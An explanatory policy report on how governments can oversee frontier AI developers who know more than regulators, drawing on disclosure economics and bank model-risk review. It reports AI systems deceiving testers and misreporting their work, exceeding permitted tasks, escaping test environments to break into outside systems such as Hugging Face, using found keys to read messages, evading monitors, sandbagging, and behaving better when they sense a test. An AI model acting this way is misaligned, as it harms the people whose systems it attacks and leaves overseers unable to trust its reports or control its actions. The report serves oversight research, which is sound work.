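# Regulatory oversight of frontier AI developers who understand their systems better than regulators

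## Why regulators know less than the firms they oversee

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Governments that want to oversee these companies are at a disadvantage because the companies build the systems, run their own tests on them and keep the records. Bank supervisors and drug agencies have long faced a similar disadvantage and have developed tools for coping with it, but it is unclear whether those tools would work on AI developers.

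### A release decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to launch in October. Its staff had seen more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than the previous model showed, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

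OpenAI used its own tests and its own standard for release. Rai mentions no official who saw the results before the company decided, though one may have. Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model, GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the previous released version, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Poor reporting on its own work was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have changed its standard. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to find out.

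Governments sometimes examine models before release. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (Eastern Eye) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In two American cases, the government relied on requests and OpenAI's goodwill. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to open access customer by customer. In August, a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of a delay to Astra, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026).

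Release is only one of the decisions that matter. Developers make a model through a long computation called training, and save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. A developer can evaluate any checkpoint, with the safeguards switched off if that helps, and can read the training records and logs alongside the scores. An outsider with ordinary customer access can test only what the company has released.

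Developers use their own models, often before release, in their research and operations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document of November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage between training and release. At that stage, OpenAI's employees can connect the model to the internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to the summary in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, both have models far more powerful than any they sell, and staff have discussed keeping future ones for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, so their claims should be treated with some caution. But if the companies did keep such models internal, an official who reviewed only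 releases would never see the most capable ones.

### Hidden information, hidden action and shared ignorance

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Here the firm knows more than the regulator. The gap takes two forms, and a third condition is easily mistaken for either of them.

Hidden information is what the firm has found but the regulator has not seen, such as a test score, an incident log, or the behaviour of an unreleased checkpoint.

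Hidden action is what the firm does out of the regulator's sight. In safety testing, this is mostly how carefully the firm looked for dangerous capabilities. The standard model comes from the economics of contracts, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a version of it. A principal hires an agent and sees the venture's profit but not the agent's effort. Profit depends on luck as well as effort, so the principal cannot enforce a contract for a stated amount of effort and has to reward results. For a regulator, the safety report takes the place of profit. When a developer reports that it found no dangerous capability, the regulator cannot tell from the report whether the AI model is harmless or the testers stopped early.

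In Milgrom's analysis, paying more for better results makes sense when better results are evidence of more effort. In safety testing, clean results may well be evidence of less effort, since people who search harder tend to find more problems. A regulator who rewards clean reports could therefore be rewarding shallow searches.

In cases of shared ignorance, the firm does not know either. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, Axios reported. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's own risk framework. An official with a copy of every company file that day would have learned that OpenAI was unsure. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that after further evaluations it now believed the model met that threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit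 them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step.

More testing settled that case, but it may not settle others, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. OpenAI reported more signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Zvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If that is right, a developer can run its tests in good faith, hand over everything, and still mislead the regulator because the model has misled the developer. Finance has a milder form of the problem. In a Systemic Risk Centre (2025) essay, the economists Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann describe bank supervision as a principal-agent problem in which the supervisor, as principal, tries to make the bank, its agent, act in society's interest. They argue that once banks hand decisions to AI, each bank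 has an agent of its own to control, and that banks generally cannot explain how that agent decides.

The right remedy depends on which of these conditions a regulator faces. Access to the firm's files is a good remedy for hidden information. It helps less with hidden action, because an official also has to know what a careful search would have looked like. Where ignorance is shared, access yields nothing new, and somebody has to run further tests or invent better ones. A firm that says "we don't know" may be honestly reporting the limits of the science, or it may have decided not to look, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

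### Why firms might disclose everything unasked

The obvious response to hidden information is to ask for it. In 1981 two economists argued that even asking might be unnecessary, an argument now called unravelling.

Suppose that five developers each hold a safety result, graded from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The regulator knows that they hold one, but not what it is. Developers may keep quiet but may not lie. Then:

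1. If all five keep quiet, the regulator can only assume the average grade, 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 lose by this, so they publish.
2. The quiet ones now hold 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The developer with the 3 publishes.
3. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, and the developer with the 2 publishes.
4. Only the worst result is still secret, and the regulator can work out what it is.

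Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that even a monopolist, which has no competitors pushing it to disclose, will reveal the quality of its product. This matters for AI, where a single company may for a time be the only one with a given capability. Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold anything from none to 100. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer reasons that with seven inside, the seller would have written seven and charged more, so there must be exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best by stating the true number.

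Milgrom reached the result independently of the particular product, in what he named a persuasion game. He gave a regulated firm and its regulator as one example of the players. Let $\theta$ be the quality of the product, $x$ the firm's data and $r(x)$ what the firm chooses to report. The firm can always report everything. It will therefore choose a vaguer report only if the audience then thinks at least as well of the product:

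$$E[\theta \mid r(x)] \ge E[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

An audience that understands the firm's motives is right on average, however, so both sides of the inequality have the same average over all possible data, $E[\theta]$. Since one side is never below the other, the two must be equal throughout, and the firm gains nothing by being vague.

If this held for AI developers, a law against lying would make a duty to disclose unnecessary. But the audience would need some way to act on its suspicions. Grossman's buyers can pay less for a vaguely labelled box, whereas the scepticism of a regulator that cannot withhold or restrict anything has no consequences for the firm.

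### Where the argument breaks down

Milgrom acknowledged that he had assumed a lot. In his model the audience can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which regulators usually cannot do. Suppose five more developers join the first five. They have run no test, but their models are just as varied, with an average grade of 3. The regulator cannot tell an untested developer from one that is hiding a result. Developers with a 3, 4 or 5 still publish. Those with a 1 or a 2 now keep quiet, because the regulator can only judge the seven silent developers by their average of about 2.6, which is higher than either grade. Unravelling stops there, and the worst results, which the regulator most needs, stay hidden.

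If officials could enforce a law requiring developers to hand over every test result they hold, the 1 and the 2 would be disclosed. A developer would then be silent only if it had not tested its model, and the regulator would have to rate that model at 3. A developer that suspected its model was a 1 or a 2 would therefore do best not to test it. Grossman's seller already knows how many apples are in the box, but a developer can choose whether to find out how its model rates. Regulators could treat a missing test as a bad sign, but only if they knew that the test existed and that the firm could have run it at reasonable cost.

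Looking can be expensive in other ways. When OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, its own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. A company that had searched less thoroughly would have had nothing to pause for. (OpenAI did search, which is to its credit.)

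Disclosure also has a cost, which both economists assume to be zero to get their main result. Grossman illustrates what this leaves out with a doctor who wants to prove his skill at treating ulcers. The patient might need four years of medical school to follow a full explanation, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" takes a few seconds to say but can't be checked. Safety evidence about AI presents some of the same difficulty. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on the most dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after long chapters on subjects ranging from health advice to whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Firms also have commercial secrets to protect, and a precise account of how a model breaks into computers would help hackers.

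Milgrom showed that when the audience can absorb only $k$ of $N$ items of data, there is an equilibrium in which the firm always presents its $k$ most favourable items. A sceptical audience will assume that the omitted items are no better than the worst one shown, but it does not learn how much worse they are. Of these models, this is probably the closest to the position of a small agency facing a large AI company.

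Evidence from other markets also counts against unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites a study by Luca and Smith in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants with the very highest hygiene ratings did not display them. Schools and restaurants are very different from AI laboratories, but a regulator who assumed that every restaurant without a displayed rating was hiding a poor one would have been wrong about the best restaurants.

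Grossman argued that a seller whose claims cannot be verified can instead guarantee against an event that anyone can observe. A buyer cannot inspect how well a factory built a car but can tell when it breaks down, and a maker of bad cars will not want to promise free repairs. In his model, the guarantee works only if the chance of a breakdown depends solely on the product's quality. But the harm an AI model does also depends on its users, and some of the harms that worry governments are too large for any company to compensate for.

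### Five tools, and the risk that comes with them

Finance and drug regulators do not rely on firms to volunteer the truth. They use five main tools:

- In model risk review, a bank has to document how it built and checked the mathematical models behind its decisions, which gives officials a written self-assessment that they can challenge.
- Backtesting sets a firm's past predictions against what then happened, so that officials get a comparison with outcomes.
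- Examiners assigned to a single bank, who can require it to correct what they find, give the supervisor a continuous view from inside.
- Drug regulators who repeat a company's analysis of its trials obtain the raw data and need not accept the company's summary.
- Advisory committees supply outside expertise on questions that an agency's own staff cannot settle.

Most of these tools bring officials and firms closer together, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator drifts towards the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an official who depends on a company for data, for help understanding it and perhaps for a future job has reasons to keep relations pleasant. Another official may have no such motive but hear the company's account of a risk so often that it comes to seem the natural view. A wide gap in knowledge makes both more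 likely. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that financial authorities already have fewer resources than the private sector and must compete for scarce expertise.

The worry is greatest with supervision, where officials have standing access to a firm's information and discretion over what to ask of it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a law article, favours supervision for these companies but acknowledges that supervisors have real power, at times with limited accountability. It would therefore use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work. Fixed rules leave officials less discretion for a firm to influence, but to write them regulators must know in advance what to ask for, and they often don't know this for frontier models.

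## What AI developers know that public tests do not show

Anyone with a customer account can question an AI model and look up its scores on published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An outside risk assessor could learn much more from the evidence the developer doesn't publish, although developers understand that evidence less well than one might expect.

### Unreleased checkpoints and withheld models

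A model's behaviour changes during training, so a developer that tests several checkpoints can see when a problem appeared and whether later training removed it. A customer sees only the released version and cannot tell whether a trait lasted throughout training or resulted from a late fix. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Comparing checkpoints showed that this control grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which training rewards the model for good results. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic searched 1,000 test transcripts from the final version of Claude Opus 4.6 and two partly trained versions for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose.

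Developers sometimes withhold an entire model from the public. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies supervised access for defensive work. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the chief executives of five large banks on the model. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the legal blog Notice & Comment, reports that the officials issued no rules, kept no written record and made no public statement.

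The government knew because Anthropic had chosen to brief senior federal officials beforehand. The bank chiefs were further removed and had no document to check the warning against. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided some independent evidence when it tested Mythos Preview and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

The public knows less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, because unreleased models normally get no system card. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to a fear that safeguards would not contain unauthorised attacks by later models. OpenAI's own account, which cited deception and overreach, is similar but not identical. Customers cannot test the model, so they cannot find out which fault mattered most.

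### Versions without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, to block them. A customer who asks for help breaking into a network and gets a refusal learns very little about whether the model could have done it. The developer can test a version that never went through refusal training, or turn the classifiers off, to estimate what the model could do for somebody who stole it or got around its safeguards.

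OpenAI reported from its investigation of GPT-6 Astra that the model escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also reported that the model combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of the system.

Government testers sometimes get similar access. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had automated defences but no human defenders, so the result does not mean that either model could break into any well-run company. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity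 test in five hours* notes that the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks. A customer who ran the same exercise would probably measure those guardrails rather than what the models can do without them.

### Training data and rewards

The GPT-6 Astra system card gives little detail about how OpenAI trained the model. Its training section has three short paragraphs, which say that OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered the data (partly to reduce personal information) and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason.

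An assessor with the full records could check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the scores. The assessor could also see what the training had rewarded, which matters because OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. If training had punished suspicious-looking reasoning, the model might have learned to leave it out while still misbehaving. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind. It also states that it built several of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, after training had finished, so the model could not have practised on them. Both claims may well be true, but a customer cannot verify them.

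Training records are also hard for an outsider to use, and an agency that simply demanded them might not know what to look for. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, accepts that developers have far more context on their own training runs than a third party could feasibly build. It argues that outside specialists could still contribute, because detecting deception takes different skills from building models. It says they could review sensitive material and publish only their conclusion.

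### Internal use and the Hugging Face break-in

A developer can learn how a model behaves on real work from logs of its employees' use. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to replay 54,218 tasks recorded while its staff used Codex, its coding tool. In each replay, the earlier conversation stayed the same, the model produced the next turn, and another AI system simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged task, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

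Customers have only their own logs, which don't record what a model does with a developer's internal systems. Government testers without the company's records have to imitate those systems. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulating the work of models inside AI companies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage.

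Harm can also happen before a model is released. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI later confirmed where the agents had come from, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Outside evaluators have since investigated the incident. Because it happened during internal testing, even a thorough test of the final model could not have caught it. A regulator would have needed to know how OpenAI isolated its tests and what the agents were doing while the tests ran.

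Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. Government testing carries the same risk. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times and found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its controls. It later encrypted Astra's checkpoints and introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. Outsiders know about these controls mainly from OpenAI's own description.

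### Alerts from monitoring

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, including tests and training runs, and the monitoring system can page staff with the authority to stop a task. An assessor can use the alerts to review near misses and see which kinds are becoming more common. In the Codex replay, OpenAI found that less serious alerts fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. It also found that alerts for searching for passwords and keys became more frequent, an increase that a single safety score would not show.

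Customers see none of these alerts. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a group of evaluation researchers centred on Princeton, point out that customers often cannot read the model's full reasoning either, because frontier developers now release only summaries of it.

The value of an alert log depends on the monitor that produced it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage without triggering the internal monitors. A log with few or no alerts might therefore mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor missed something. AISI reports that it has been attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to see how well they hold up. Such results would help a regulator decide how much to trust a log with few or no alerts.

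### What the staff think

The people who ran the tests know which results surprised them and which tests they wouldn't rely on. System cards leave out much of this. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Dan Selsam, another OpenAI researcher, warned in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when the models believe nobody is watching.

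People who resign in protest are not typical employees, and a regulator would also want to hear from those who stayed. Some outsiders have obtained evidence close to this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Customers see only the published text, which omits the doubts that staff raised.

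### How well developers understand their own models

In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic acknowledges problems with safety testing. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on safety tests, and "good ones are hard to build" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Results can change when the tester switches from multiple-choice to open questions or rearranges the answer options. A model that refuses every question about suicide will do well on a test that counts refusals, even though it fails people who need help.

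Tests that ask single questions also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who seems to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest a romance scam. Anthropic therefore simulates the whole conversation and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

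Developers then have to mark thousands of these conversations, and they increasingly use AI models to do it. An AI judge may pass an answer that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. In August, Anthropic tested how well a model could judge proposals for safety research, and the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging research proposals is a different task from marking safety tests, so the figure is only a rough guide to the reliability of AI judges. But even if a regulator obtained all of a company's scores, those scores would include any mistakes the judges had made.

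Anthropic's broader risk assessments have weaknesses too. METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. Anyone assessing a new model before release lacks that evidence, as does anyone assessing a model that stays inside the company.

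### Evaluation awareness

Test results can also mislead because a model that notices it is being tested for dangerous abilities may underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, according to O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at which models express awareness of being tested at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. OpenAI reported that when Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, the model expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures count only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags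 gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

A simple calculation shows why the unwritten cases matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. When it does not recognise the test, it misbehaves in a share $m$ of runs. The tester then sees

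$$\text{observed rate} = (1-a)\,m.$$

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it did so only in runs it did not recognise as tests, its rate in those runs would be higher. The rate would be 0.34%, which is still small, if it had recognised half of all the runs as tests, and 17% if it had recognised 99% of them. Nobody can directly measure the share it recognised. Apollo had three days for its testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

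Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness and less common when they added it. OpenAI tried to allow for this effect in its Codex replay by excluding every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious alerts than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, although the models may have had suspicions they did not voice in the remaining tasks.

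### What government testers found

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that outsiders can find things that a developer's own tests miss. Before the model's release, AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises, with the classifiers off, in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When AISI published the findings on 28 September 2026, Help Net Security reported that Astra had completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's system card gives a lower rate for Astra, 60 of 499 samples, which fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the test.

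OpenAI had run its own test of much the same question, planting a tempting but off-limits target in some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra therefore looked much safer than Sol on OpenAI's test, although it looked more dangerous on AISI's. OpenAI did warn that a rate of zero on two planted targets would not show that Astra respects every boundary. Still, a regulator who had read only OpenAI's result would have thought the question more settled than it was.

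AISI made its finding with a new test, modelled on earlier cases in which AI models had attacked real software projects. Reading OpenAI's files would not have been enough. AISI needed special access to run the test, because a customer could not have obtained the model before release or turned off its classifiers.

This finding may overstate the danger. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the test exaggerates the danger, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that tests understate it. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card. In earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before attacking, so a model's stated belief that nothing is real is little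 assurance that it would spare real targets.

American officials have also found faults that a developer had missed. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and discovered two new security flaws. Its testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early access helped the testers understand the system, but they carried out the attacks on the released product. Expertise seems to have mattered at least as much as access.

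### When benchmarks stop being useful

Most outsiders have no special access and rely on public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the top, so its scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI reported that five models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, all scored between 95.1 and 95.6 on HealthBench Consensus, part of a public set of tests on health questions called HealthBench. The same five scored between 51.8 and 64.7 on the harder HealthBench Professional, so anyone who looked only at HealthBench Consensus would have seen almost no progress.

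If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must be reproducing some of the errors, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Testers also make mistakes in running a benchmark. A misconfiguration led OpenAI to correct Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September, 19 days after it published the system card.

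Private tests also become less useful once models can solve them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, Engadget reported. AISI can still use the test to compare how long models take and how much they cost to run, but not to find out whether the next model could break into something harder. A misconfigured router had also given the models an easier start than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security.

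Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Outsiders with small budgets may therefore underestimate a model even if they make no mistakes. A typical Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 cost $168, but Chen and colleagues report that testing several agents on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

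### What access would fix and what it would not

An official with access to a developer's models and records could settle many factual questions, such as whether a model that refuses a dangerous request is able to fulfill it, whether test questions leaked into the training data, what the training rewarded, and what unreleased models did in internal tests. The developer already has the evidence to answer most of these questions.

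Access has to last long enough to be useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with Astra before its release and got four, NPR reported. A voluntary standard that SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment because it had so little time. A company could grant more time, or a law could require it, without any scientific advance.

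Even a regulator with every file could not answer some questions. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. He did not think this made testing pointless, and saw fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. But developers lack a reliable way to measure unspoken evaluation awareness or to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. AISI, for example, describes its own Zero Energy results as a minimum.

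Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need deeper access to deal with evaluation awareness, including the ability to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. With this access, outsiders could help with the research, but they would not receive a finished method. OpenAI itself is still investigating whether monitoring a model's internal activity could replace reading its chain of thought.

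Even with access to the logs, it is hard to measure what AI agents did, because they produce far more text than people can read. The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in therefore used other AI agents to search the logs for harmful actions. According to Chen and colleagues, the evaluators acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases.

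## Model risk review: how banks must challenge their own models

Few agencies have the staff or the data to check every mathematical model at every bank by rebuilding it. American supervisors instead expect each bank to show that competent, independent people have challenged its models and that the bank acted on what they found. The supervisors then judge how well the models were challenged.

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) calls the critical review of models "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, the independence to stay objective, and the influence inside the bank to force changes.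 Neither a skilled junior analyst who cannot delay a launch nor a senior committee that cannot follow the mathematics meets this standard.

Model risk review is mainly a remedy for hidden action, because a file of objections, replies and corrections gives some evidence of how hard the bank looked for problems. The file won't help with something that neither the bank nor its critics know.

### The review cycle

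Take a model that a bank uses to decide mortgage applications. The steps overlap in practice, but they run roughly as follows:

1. The bank enters the model in an inventory of everything it uses or is developing. A good inventory also shows when several models rest on the same data or assumption and could therefore fail together.
2. The developers write a statement of purpose, in this case to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. The purpose guides their choice of data and tests. Together with the amount of lending that depends on the model, it also determines how material the model is, and so how rigorous the review should be.
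3. Reviewers test its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and judgements make sense. Where the theory is hard to assess directly, they can compare the model with others.
4. They check the quality and relevance of the data, and look at how the model performs on borrowers and years that the developers held back.
5. Independent validators decide how far the bank can rely on the model. This normally happens before first use. A bank with an urgent need can start earlier, but it should then restrict the model or watch it more closely.
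6. The bank sets limits on use. A sound mortgage model can still do damage if somebody applies it to business loans, so a new use calls for new analysis.
7. Staff monitor the model as markets and customers change, and compare its estimates with the defaults that follow (backtesting). If it has drifted, they adjust or rebuild it.
8. Internal auditors check that the bank followed its own process, and government examiners review the record and question the people behind it.

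An examiner who relies on this record is judging an argument about the model, but a bank can produce the paperwork without having had the argument. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, points out that Enron had a risk committee and Arthur Andersen had quality controls. Both existed on paper but were designed to confirm decisions rather than challenge them.

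There is little evidence on how well banks challenge their own models. In a survey reported in Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*, 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks rated their model governance as mature. Moody's defined "mature" as having a central inventory, risk tiers, independent validation and oversight. The banks rated themselves, and a bank could have all four and still approve bad models.

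### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original American guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. According to American Banker, banks had relied before the 2008 financial crisis on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

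SR 11-7 was formally guidance, which is supposed to be advisory, but the law firm Davis Polk says examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Whatever its legal status, banks had reason to comply because the examiners who read their validation files could cause problems for them.

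On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's version, *Model Risk Management* (2026, Bulletin 2026-13), also withdrew the booklet that OCC examiners had used for model reviews. The agencies kept effective challenge and most of the cycle, but changed three things that matter here.

The guidance now has a narrower audience and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It is relevant to smaller banks only if they have unusually large or complex exposure to models. A bank may decide that a minor model needs little more than an entry in its model inventory and some monitoring.

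The agencies also stopped enforcing the guidance as a standard, writing that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model risk management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped validation will presumably have to argue that the omission was unsafe, unsound or illegal, which is harder than showing that a document is missing.

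Finally, the agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. They explained that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic systems.

Banks took SR 11-7 seriously, even though it was non-binding, because examiners could insist that they follow it, backed by the law on unsafe practices. Without those examiners or that law, a frontier AI developer given the same text could ignore it.

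Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), in its 2023 supervisory statement SS1/23, counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, whereas the American definition covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. Moody's reads SS1/23 as covering decision-support tools and AI components embedded in a bank's workflows. A system that drafts a credit assessment in words could therefore fall under SS1/23, while SR 26-2 excludes it on two grounds. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the bank's whole approach to model risk. The consultancy CRA (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent.

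### The OCC's framework for generative AI

The exclusion left banks without federal guidance on the AI systems that were changing fastest. The American Banker contributor accepted that a framework built for older statistical models did not fit large language models, but objected that the agencies had removed it without replacing it.

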